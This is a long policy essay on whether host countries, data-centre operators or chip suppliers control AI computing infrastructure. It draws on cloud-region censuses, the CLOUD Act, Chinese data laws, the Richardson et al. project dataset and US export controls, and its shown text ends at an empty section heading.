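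The user count does not measure control either. AI developers also sell their models through other companies' clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to switch the chips running those models to its own research. Epoch AI generally includes these chips in the total for Anthropic, which pays for the computing, but not for OpenAI, which before 2026 took a share of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Whether these chips are included could change the developers' totals by 10 to 25 per cent.

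## The view that the host country is in control

Many governments assume that a country controls the data centres on its soil. This assumption is well founded for layers 1 and 2. The state grants or refuses the building permit, regulates the utility that supplies the electricity, and commands the police who can enter the site. The owner cannot easily escape this control by moving, because the building is fixed and, as Cruzes argues, power, cooling, network delay and reliability all limit where else the computing could go.

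The host has a legal advantage too. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that states can enforce territorial jurisdiction more readily than any other kind, and that even small states have it. If a Norwegian court wants a server in Norway switched off, it can send officers to the building. A foreign court would have to work through the company that owns the server, and Norway could object.

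For some countries, the machines may also be the only way to enforce rules on AI. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers, and the European Union has a market that developers want to sell in. A country with neither could still require legal checks when a model and its data arrive at a local data centre. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives enforcing standards and managing access as reasons the location of compute matters to governments.

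### National plans to build at home

The European Union has one of the largest plans of this kind. Richardson and colleagues note that the EU treats domestic data centres and clouds as essential to European sovereignty, and that India's data-centre policy makes a similar case for hosting at home. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* assigns €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 to "AI factories", public supercomputing centres for training and adapting AI models. It also proposes up to five gigafactories, each four times as powerful, with €20 billion from an investment scheme. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan Q&A* adds that the EU aims to at least triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

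The AI factories are ahead of schedule. The plan called for at least 13 by 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* counted 19 after one year. The gigafactories are at an earlier stage. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, found firm commitments for only about €1 billion and notes that the chips will still be American.

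The European Commission considers who owns infrastructure as well as where it is. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four "sovereignty tiers" in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. More sensitive infrastructure must meet stricter requirements for European ownership and location.

Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which is already running, appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A government department sponsors the $3.54 billion project, and the Emirati company G42 provides the infrastructure. The project uses more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips as accelerators. Deloitte handles the implementation and Oracle operates the cloud. The project's backers stress that sensitive government data will stay in the emirate. That promise is about where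 the data is kept, and American companies still supply layer 3 and do most of the work at layers 4 and 6.

This division of labour is common. In August 2026 the index covered 185 projects, 59 per cent of them for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and probably more, because some entries do not specify a chip. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American clouds has only moved its dependence to another layer. However, projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent of the index between April and August.

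### Compute North and Compute South

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins wanted to know which countries had AI computing on their territory that they could govern. They studied the public cloud, which is computing that anyone can rent on demand, and chose six companies that held most of the market: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company divides its service into cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres near a named city. Customers must choose a region to run their work in.

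In October 2023 the researchers went through the companies' websites and customer interfaces, listed every region and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They treated the A100 (launched in 2020) and the H100 (2023) as the most relevant chips for training AI models. The older V100 was better suited to running trained models. They found neither of the other two chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in any region. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the results.

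The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of them, across 30 countries. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but the American ones had much better chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the term "Compute North" for the 17 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, that had chips fit for training. Another 13 had only V100s and form the "Compute South". All other countries belong to the "Compute Desert", including nine that had cloud regions but no GPUs to rent. One of those nine was the United Arab Emirates, which CNAS now ranks with Japan as one of the two biggest spenders on sovereign AI.

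"Compute North vs. Compute South" argues that the three groups of countries have different powers over AI. A government in the Compute North could require developers to have their models and data audited before training begins, and so influence which systems reach the world market. A government in the Compute South could decide which systems run locally but would have little say over how developers make them. Poor countries in the Compute Desert have few prospects of using compute to influence AI.

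The count is sound, but it measures availability rather than quantity, so a region with a handful of A100s counts the same as one with thousands. The interviewees expected the true quantities, which the companies keep secret, to show even more concentration in the United States. The census also left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters.

The OECD now runs an automated version, described in *AI compute*, that covers more types of chip. It still cannot count the chips, and it puts Nvidia's A100 in the same top tier as the far newer B300. It does not yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave, so it misses the Stargate site at Abilene.

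The count of host countries is more reliable than the inference that those countries can govern the infrastructure they host. Interviewees told the researchers that developers could usually send training work to American cloud regions without much loss of performance, so a country that demanded an audit before training might lose the customer. The World Bank similarly describes compute as highly tradable across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs of building at home.

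Some work is harder to move. One interviewee mentioned European organisations that need to train large models on data that cannot leave Europe. Services such as voice assistants also work better on machines near their users. Host countries may therefore have more control over the use of AI than over its development, even if they belong to the Compute North.

### Whose data centre and whose chips

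The 2024 paper did not consider the nationality of the cloud companies. It described this as an important omission, because home-country laws such as the US CLOUD Act of 2018 also apply to data centres abroad.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore ask three questions about each country: how much AI compute is on its territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the companies whose chips the data centres use are. They kept the earlier method but extended it to nine providers with about 70 per cent of the global market, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud.

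ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. The ownership figures below come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, and the chip figures from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

| Level | Main result | Countries that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 26 AI-equipped regions in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the EU | 33 (24 with chips for training, 9 only for running models) |
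| Ownership of data centres | American companies run 87 regions, Chinese 39, European 6 | United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Origin of chips | Over 95 per cent from American chip companies | United States and China |

The Decoder counts 32 host countries instead of 33, which doesn't change the pattern. Brazil and South Africa are the only host countries on their continents. Both have regions on their territory, but foreign companies run them, so neither country has control at the ownership level. The few European countries whose own companies run regions still rely on foreign chips. American companies run 87 regions, but only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run regions must be abroad. In the EU, at least 21 of the 27 regions must belong to companies from outside Europe.

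The ownership result depends partly on which providers were sampled. The sample includes no Brazilian or Japanese company, so neither country could have qualified at the ownership level. The study acknowledges that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. Richardson and colleagues examine the same question with a wider sample of 775 data centres outside the United States.

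A country can also lose its place at the territorial level. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s, but the follow-up found AI compute in no South American country except Brazil. Either the providers withdrew the old chips or the researchers stopped counting them as useful for AI. Both explanations suggest that a host needs a supply of newer chips to keep its position.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that the level at which sovereignty should be measured depends on what a government wants. Attracting data centres can make a country's supply of computing more secure, for example, but the data centres also use its energy, water and land.

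### What the host can and cannot do

Control over layers 1 and 2 gives the host several powers. Its power to refuse a permit is strongest before construction, when it can still decide whose data centre to admit. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, looked for signs of such choices in the 2023 census, using statistical models to compare the location of American and Chinese cloud regions with trade, security ties and past conflicts between states.

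Countries that imported more from one of the two powers hosted more of its cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with one of them were much less likely to host its providers, even after allowing for trade. The paper takes this as evidence that host governments choose strategically. That is plausible, but cloud companies may also avoid hostile countries on their own, and the statistics cannot fully separate the two explanations.

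A host government can shut down any machine by cutting its power, whoever owns it, unless the site can generate enough of its own. But it cannot single out one user this way. Disconnecting a campus to stop a foreign AI developer would also cut off any local hospitals and ministries that used the same cloud.

Inspection is more precise. Norway now requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Other countries could go further and send inspectors, who could count the racks and read the electricity meter. But to learn what the chips are computing, inspectors would need records from someone with administrator access.

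The police can also seize the machines, which reliably takes them away from their owner but may not give the state a working AI cluster. The state would still need passwords, software and engineers who knew the system. It might not be able to read the stored data either, since, as S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains, encryption makes data unreadable without the keys.

Control over the land and the police does not give the host country administrator access to the machines, since the provider's engineers can run them from another country. It also does not give the host country new chips, which depend on the supplier and on American export licences.

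The cloud provider also chooses the customers. The host country can forbid a provider to serve certain people and punish its local subsidiary for disobeying. That threat may work well against a company with staff and property in the country. But the host usually depends on the provider to identify its customers, so it exercises this power through layer 6.

Governments increasingly seem to accept that having a data center within their borders is not enough to give them control. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many now insist on full operational control, and some on majority local ownership. Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products often rearrange a country's dependence rather than end it.

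### Whether partial control is enough

A defender of the host-country view can reply that no country controls every layer, so it is unfair to expect the host to. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, published by the Brookings Institution. They define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make its own decisions, without requiring self-sufficiency. They argue that almost no country can achieve full control, because a few places dominate essential inputs, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Even the EU, which they rank among the three leaders overall, lacks a leading position in computing hardware.

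Their alternative is "managed interdependence". A government lists what it depends on at each layer and decides which dependencies it can realistically reduce. It then spreads its purchases across suppliers and allies, and uses technical standards and public contracts to make sure it can switch between them. As a host country, Abu Dhabi could bargain over the terms of service if it were able to move its government software from Oracle to another provider. Otherwise, its control of the site would give it little more than the power to shut down its own services.

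Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to these governments, donate to Brookings. Tanner and colleagues disclose the donations and say that they did not affect the findings. Their advice to keep markets open suits those companies, but the evidence on chips supports their central claim that full control is infeasible.

CSET offers a framework for judging how much control a country needs. CSET first considers why the country wants sovereign AI (national interest, technological sovereignty or soft power), and then which layers it builds at home. The layers extend beyond the data centre, from energy and chips to models and applications. CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty".

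In CSET's account, Singapore mainly wants soft power. It uses American and Chinese clouds but develops its own language models for Southeast Asia, and foreign ownership of the machines does little to hinder that. France mainly wants technological sovereignty. It supports its own AI companies and European data centres but still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, so its control is only partial and the sovereignty it wants remains vulnerable. CSET observes that the United States can keep close ties to its allies' AI systems through chips, cloud services and models even as those allies become more autonomous.

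Partial control therefore lets a government keep out an unwelcome project, tax the site or keep certain data in the country, but it does not guarantee access to computing during a dispute with suppliers. The government could threaten to cut off the site's electricity in response, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before providers look elsewhere. The existing building would stay, but its owner could build the next campus and install the next generation of chips in another country.

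## The view that the company running the site is in control

On this view, the company that runs a data centre controls it, because the company decides which people, equipment and customers to admit, keeps the records, and can stop serving someone. A government that wants to know what a data centre is doing, or to keep a particular user off it, usually has to go through that company. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on the oversight roles of compute providers, suggest that operators could therefore keep records for governments, verify what AI companies promise about their use of compute, and enforce rules.

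The operator's home government can use these powers abroad through the nationality principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate. For example, the US government has no police in Malaysia, but if an American company runs a site there, the company's headquarters, directors and bank accounts are in the United States, within reach of American courts. The government can order the parent company to have the Malaysian site carry out its instructions.

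A home government can do more through administrator access, which usually goes with layer 6, than through the physical access that goes with layer 5. An engineer in Seattle can probably carry out an order to copy a file or suspend an account without help from anyone in Malaysia, but an order to disconnect a row of servers requires someone at the site, who is subject to Malaysian law.

### The CLOUD Act as a precedent

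The United States already has a law that works this way, the CLOUD Act, which grew out of a dispute over one email account. American prosecutors in a drugs case served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in a data centre in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. In July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not apply to data stored abroad, but several other American courts disagreed. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, and the court ruled the following month that the new law had made the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*.

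Congress stated in the *CLOUD Act* that investigators were losing access to data abroad even though the companies holding it were subject to American jurisdiction. The Act requires those companies to disclose communications and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that this phrase replaces location as the test for disclosure.

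The customer records matter most for AI because they normally show who rented a cloud provider's chips, how many and for how long. An American investigator could demand these records from an American provider without asking the country where the chips are. The older route was a request to the host government under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and a developer could finish training a model before the records arrived. Successful requests took ten months on average, according to *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*.

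The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), however, sets out the Act's limits. To obtain the contents of an account, prosecutors must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a specific crime. They may not collect data in bulk. The Act is therefore of little use for monitoring AI workloads continuously, or for checking on a developer that nobody suspects of a crime.

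It also applies only to companies that let users send and receive communications and companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network. A cloud company that rents out GPUs seems to fit the second description. A landlord that supplies power, cooling and guards does not obviously fit either, and it would have trouble producing data from servers it cannot log in to. The precedent is therefore much stronger for layer 6 than for layer 5.

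The CLOUD Act covers disclosure and does not let the US government make a provider cut off a customer, so the government would need another legal authority to do that. In June 2026 it used export controls to direct the AI developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected but took both models offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. Anthropic was not acting as a site operator, but the episode is good evidence of how quickly a home government can make a company refuse service.

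### When a company is close enough to the United States

The legal test is looser than the word "nationality" suggests. The Justice Department explains that a foreign company may come under American jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States, even if its owners and headquarters are elsewhere. Data held by an American company's foreign subsidiary is a harder case, because a court would have to decide how much control the parent has over the data.

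Legal scholars at the University of Cologne reached similar conclusions in an opinion for the German interior ministry, described in Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. They found that US authorities can obtain data a German subsidiary stores in Germany if the US parent has ultimate control. They thought purely European companies might also be exposed through their American business. The opinion considers both the CLOUD Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Intelligence agencies have not needed a separate warrant for each target under Section 702, so the safeguards the Justice Department describes do not cover every way of obtaining the data.

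Encryption offers uncertain protection. The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act neither requires companies to decrypt data nor stops them from doing so. If only the customer holds the keys, a provider may have nothing readable to hand over. But the Cologne scholars warn that a provider that cannot access its customers' data by design could breach its duty to preserve evidence and face heavy fines. Heise cites no case of this happening, so it is better read as a risk than as settled law.

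Other countries have comparable powers. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its more than 60 parties to have the power to order a company in their territory to produce data it controls, with no exception for data stored abroad. The U.S. Justice Department lists France, Ireland, Norway, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the states that assert this authority. The department has an interest in making the American law look ordinary, but the convention's wording supports its account. The United States differs in how many of the world's cloud companies it can give orders to.

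### China's counterpart laws

China's laws give its government a broader claim on its companies. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. This includes a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Zambia or Bangladesh. The Data Security Law can also apply to data processing outside China that harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations, according to Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

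Article 36 of the same law also bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains. A company that received an American warrant for records in Shanghai would therefore break Chinese law if it complied without that approval.

Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, argues that this asymmetry is deliberate. Chinese companies have to classify and protect data, keep it in the country and seek approval to move it, while no independent court can review the state's own access to it. The state also does not have to disclose when it has used that access, so outsiders cannot tell how often Beijing has used a Chinese operator to reach a data centre abroad. China's system does differ from the American warrant system, though it differs less from American intelligence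 collection.

*China's National Security Laws*, an overview by the American research organisation CNA, describes the laws as vaguely worded and open to broad interpretation, and says they could justify demands for data or encryption keys from foreign companies operating in China. NCSC (2023), a US counterintelligence bulletin, warns that Beijing may also be able to compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to help its intelligence services. A government can therefore also gain influence over a site through its staff, whatever the nationality of their employer.

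### A count of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the share of the world's computing that governments could reach through operators. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. They then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves, and ran further searches where Perplexity returned nothing clear. They excluded the United States because sites there are already under American jurisdiction.

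The resulting dataset covers 775 existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 123 countries. It runs to the third quarter of 2024 and records $360 billion of investment. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for compute. The table gives their figures for operators, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Operator's nationality | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
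|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| (of which outside China) | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Any other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half the investment. The average American-run project has about four times the recorded investment of the average project in the rest of the dataset. Twenty-six countries had investment known to be run by American companies but none known to be run by Chinese companies. Eight countries, including Ghana and Senegal, had the reverse, and five had both. A host country unhappy with American jurisdiction may therefore have no Chinese operator already there to turn to, and vice versa.

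Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment. They seem to have added the American 48 per cent to the Chinese 5 per cent, but most of the Chinese investment is in China, where those companies are domestic. The table implies a foreign share of 49 per cent (48 American plus 1 Chinese, with almost nothing from other foreign operators) and a domestic share of about 15 per cent instead of 11. Even after this small correction, foreign companies run over three times as much of the investment as domestic ones.

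The proxy is a bigger problem because construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and many projects do not publish their value. Operators from countries other than the host, the United States and China run 12 per cent of the projects, or about 93, but their recorded investment rounds to zero. Some of these sites must be small, but others probably have no published value. If large American companies announce their spending more often than regional ones, the dataset will overstate the American share.

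Some of the money may also never be spent. About 12 per cent of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, and the rate was 36 per cent in Russia and 30 per cent in Malaysia and Pakistan. Political and regulatory problems in the host country were among the most common causes. The search also asked about "sovereign" projects, which may have favoured ones with government backing over ordinary commercial data centres, although the dataset contains many of both.

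### How much of the world's compute

To estimate the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction, Richardson and colleagues add two shares. They take 54 per cent of the world's compute to be in the United States, where the claim rests on territory. Of the other 46 per cent, they assume that American companies operate 48 per cent, as in the dataset:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The United States could therefore have a legal claim on about 76 per cent of the world's compute. Only 22 of those 76 percentage points come from sites that American companies run abroad. The other 54 come from sites in the United States, so they support the view that the host country is in control at least as much as the view that the operator is.

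The total depends heavily on assumptions about the missing operators and about China. The table gives the paper's two results and three variations on them.

| Assumption | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American operators run 48% abroad (the paper's main estimate) | 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 | 76% |
| American operators run 56% abroad, as for AI investment (the paper's upper estimate) | 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.56 | 80% |
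| Investment with no known operator divides in the same way as the rest | 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75 | 89% |
| All investment with no known operator is American-run | 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.84 | 93% |
| American companies run nothing in China and half of what is elsewhere | 0.54 + 0.31 × 0.50 | 70% |

The paper's main estimate assumes that none of the investment without a known operator is American-run. That is cautious, since American companies run three-quarters of the investment whose operator is known. But the 93 per cent figure is implausible, because some of the unknown operators must be local companies. Richardson and colleagues identified more than $10 billion of projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no sign of an American or Chinese operator.

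The last row corrects for the dataset's poor coverage of China. Chinese companies' projects in China account for only about 4 per cent of the recorded investment, but China has about a third of the hyperscale capacity outside the United States, or 15 per cent of the world's, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, also the source of the 54 per cent figure. If American companies run nothing in China, the dataset's 48 per cent can apply only to the remaining 31 per cent of world capacity. Without the Chinese projects, the American share of the dataset rises to about 50 per cent. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in Chinese data could make their estimate too high, and by this calculation the effect is about six points.

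The 54 per cent figure measures capacity in megawatts, although Synergy's headline is about the number of sites. It covers large data centres belonging to 19 cloud and internet companies, and includes power for ordinary web servers and storage as well as AI chips. Later Synergy research, reported in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026), found that hyperscalers hold only 48 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, with 32 per cent on companies' own premises and 20 per cent in other colocation sites. The calculation therefore applies a figure for about half the industry to all of it. This matters less for AI, which is concentrated in large data centres, but it is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between 76 and 80 per cent.

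### Which company is the operator

The dataset counts both site operators (layer 5) and cloud providers (layer 6) as operators, which is a serious weakness when the question is whether the company running the building has control. The researchers' list of default operators includes Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services, and Equinix, which mainly sells colocation. They checked each case by hand to make sure the company was acting as an operator, but their definition covers both roles.

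A home government's power over a company's customers depends on whether the company runs only the building or also the servers. If Equinix houses a German bank's own servers in Frankfurt, the American government could probably make Equinix hand over the bank's contract, entry logs and electricity records. It might also make Equinix stop serving the bank, if some American law allowed that. It could not make Equinix hand over files from servers that only the bank can log in to. If the bank rents its machines from Amazon instead, the government could obtain usage records and perhaps the files, and Amazon could close the account from another country.

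Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud shows the problem in reverse. Oracle operates the cloud, so the project would count as American-operated, but the Emirati company G42 provides the infrastructure. The US government could order Oracle to suspend a customer or withdraw its engineers. It would have no comparable power over whoever controls access to the building, unless G42's American business brought it under US jurisdiction too.

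Leasing makes the split common. Oladimeji reports that hyperscalers own only about 60 per cent of their capacity. Landlords may hold layer 5 for much of the rest, so it is safer to read the 48 per cent as the share in which an American company holds layer 5, layer 6 or both. The companies with the most American-run investment are probably cloud companies, so most of that investment should involve layer 6, but the published figures do not separate the two layers.

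### What newer figures add

Richardson and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026 with the same data, by then almost two years old. Newer figures exist for parts of the calculation. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* shows that the American share of hyperscale capacity had risen to 55 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Using that figure raises the result from 76 to 77 per cent.

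A chart in the bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives a much higher starting figure. It credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for an estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute and China 15 per cent. Putting 75 per cent into the sum would give 87 per cent, but that assumes American operators run almost half of the remaining compute, most of which the chart places in China. If they run half of only the 10 per cent that is in neither country, the total is 80 per cent. The chart also does not make clear whether "controls" refers to location or ownership, so it is weak support for any exact figure.

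Counting by company avoids having to add territory and operators together. In August 2026 Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had 57 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity, at home and abroad, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Meta, Oracle, Apple and CoreWeave, all American, were also among the ten largest. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025. This is a minimum for American companies because it leaves out CoreWeave and SpaceX. The estimate counts chips by their owner, not by the company running the building.

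The foreign part of the sum can also be checked against the cloud census by Hawkins and colleagues, in which American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 AI-equipped cloud regions outside the United States, or 58 per cent. That is close to the 56 per cent of AI investment in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, though the two studies used different methods. The census gave every region the same weight, so the match could be partly luck. Even so, it makes it more likely that American companies run about half of the AI capacity abroad, at least at layer 6.

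### Whether a host can remove the hook

Some governments have responded by trying to keep foreign companies out of the operator's role. CSIS describes demands for local operational control and majority local ownership. If companies met these demands in full, an American parent would have less control over the data, which would weaken its duty to produce it. Local ownership alone would probably not be enough, because an American court might still find grounds for jurisdiction if American engineers kept administrator access or the local company did substantial business in the United States.

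Buyers of the "sovereign" products that American cloud companies sell keep more of their ties to those companies, and Stanford HAI expects them to remain "structurally dependent" on the sellers for the long term, according to CIO Dive. A local partner that runs the building but needs the American company's updates and support still has a supplier under American jurisdiction. This gives the American government less leverage than direct control of the machines would, because withdrawing support takes time to have an effect and does not reveal what the machines are doing.

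Replacing the foreign operator can also leave the host country with a worse data centre. Richardson and colleagues note that some countries may reasonably accept American jurisdiction in return for a large, working AI site. They expect that Washington would in practice have to negotiate its claims with host governments, and they suggest that it encourage American companies to keep operating in strategically important places. In this they concede a good deal to critics of the view. If the company sells its business or hands operations to a local partner, its home government loses its basis for jurisdiction while the chips stay where they are.

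The United States also has no direct leverage through operators over the 52 per cent of foreign investment with no known American operator. Yet American companies had some role, including as hardware suppliers, in projects that made up 68 per cent of all investment and 93 per cent of AI investment. Every AI project with available information about its GPUs used American-designed ones. Richardson and colleagues therefore rank operators as possibly the United States' second most far-reaching means of regulating AI abroad, after export controls on chips.

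## The view that the chip supplier and its government are in control

The case for treating export controls as more important than operators is that a data centre cannot run AI without chips. A few companies, most of them American, design the most advanced AI chips. On this view, those companies and the US government can influence every later layer, because they can make a sale depend on who installs the chips, who guards the building and who may use the machines.

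Egan (2025) makes this case at length in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for CNAS. Like Sastry and colleagues, Egan argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Egan puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at about 90 per cent. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them.

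The GPU figure leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it overstates how much buyers depend on Nvidia. A customer that Nvidia turns away might be able to buy from AMD or Google instead. But these are all American designs, and the US government can restrict the export of any of them, so it is in a stronger position than any one supplier.

Egan compares this position to American influence over the dollar-based financial system. In 2012 the United States used that influence to have SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, disconnect Iranian banks. The comparison works well for future chip purchases but less well for chips already delivered, because they keep working after supply is cut off, while a bank loses SWIFT as soon as the network disconnects it.

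### What a supplier can do before delivery

A supplier can refuse a sale without proving any wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June 2025 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Megaspeed had not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

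The government can also block a sale the supplier wants to make. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the government sets policy and that the company's responsibility is to comply.

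There is some evidence that refusing to sell chips hurts the buyer. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The controls made DeepSeek's work harder, but it stayed near the frontier, releasing its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance.

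A government can ration chip exports instead of banning them. Egan reports that the United States agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. When BIS reopened some chip sales to China in January 2026, it limited them to half the volume of the same product sold to American customers. One of the bills now attached to Congress's annual defence bill would go further and bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

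A supplier can also set terms that no law requires. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. A small cloud company that cannot get comparable chips elsewhere has little choice but to accept, whereas a hyperscaler that designs its own chips would have more bargaining power.

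### What a supplier can do after delivery

The main power that remains after delivery is over the next order. Egan's figures give a rough idea of its strength. The computing used to train notable AI models doubles about every five and a half months, which is a factor of about 20 over two years:

2^(24 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 21

If a site that could train a leading model today received no new chips for two years, it would then have about a twentieth of the computing needed to train a leading model. Better algorithms would partly make up for this. Egan reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so after two years the site could match today's leading model with an eighth of its chips. Withholding new chips can therefore stop a customer from training leading models, but the site would still be useful for most ordinary work. The figures for both trends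 date from mid-2025, and the trends may have changed since.

Spare parts matter sooner, because large clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on Meta's cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s, or nearly eight a day. Problems with the GPUs or their memory caused more than half of them. A restart can fix many such faults, but some chips need replacing. An owner who couldn't get replacements or repairs would probably lose capacity gradually, and could slow the loss by taking parts from other machines.

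The best precedent for withdrawing support comes from chip factories. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2022, American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The company's expansion suffered, but it kept producing and turned increasingly to Chinese equipment. A data centre would probably cope better with losing its supplier's support, because its machinery is far simpler.

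Firmware, the software built into hardware, could in theory give a supplier faster control. Egan describes how British and American officials came to see Huawei's 5G equipment as a risk because a vendor keeps privileged access to a network after installing it. Congress authorised another $3 billion in 2024 to help rural American carriers remove such equipment, and BT put its own costs at around $646 million over five years. AI chip suppliers also issue updates that customers rely on for security and performance.

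There is no good evidence, however, that Nvidia can switch off a customer's chips remotely. After Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20, the company said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but it would also lose foreign customers if they found such a switch. Nvidia could more realistically withhold updates, but the existing software would keep running.

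### How an approval reaches past layer 3

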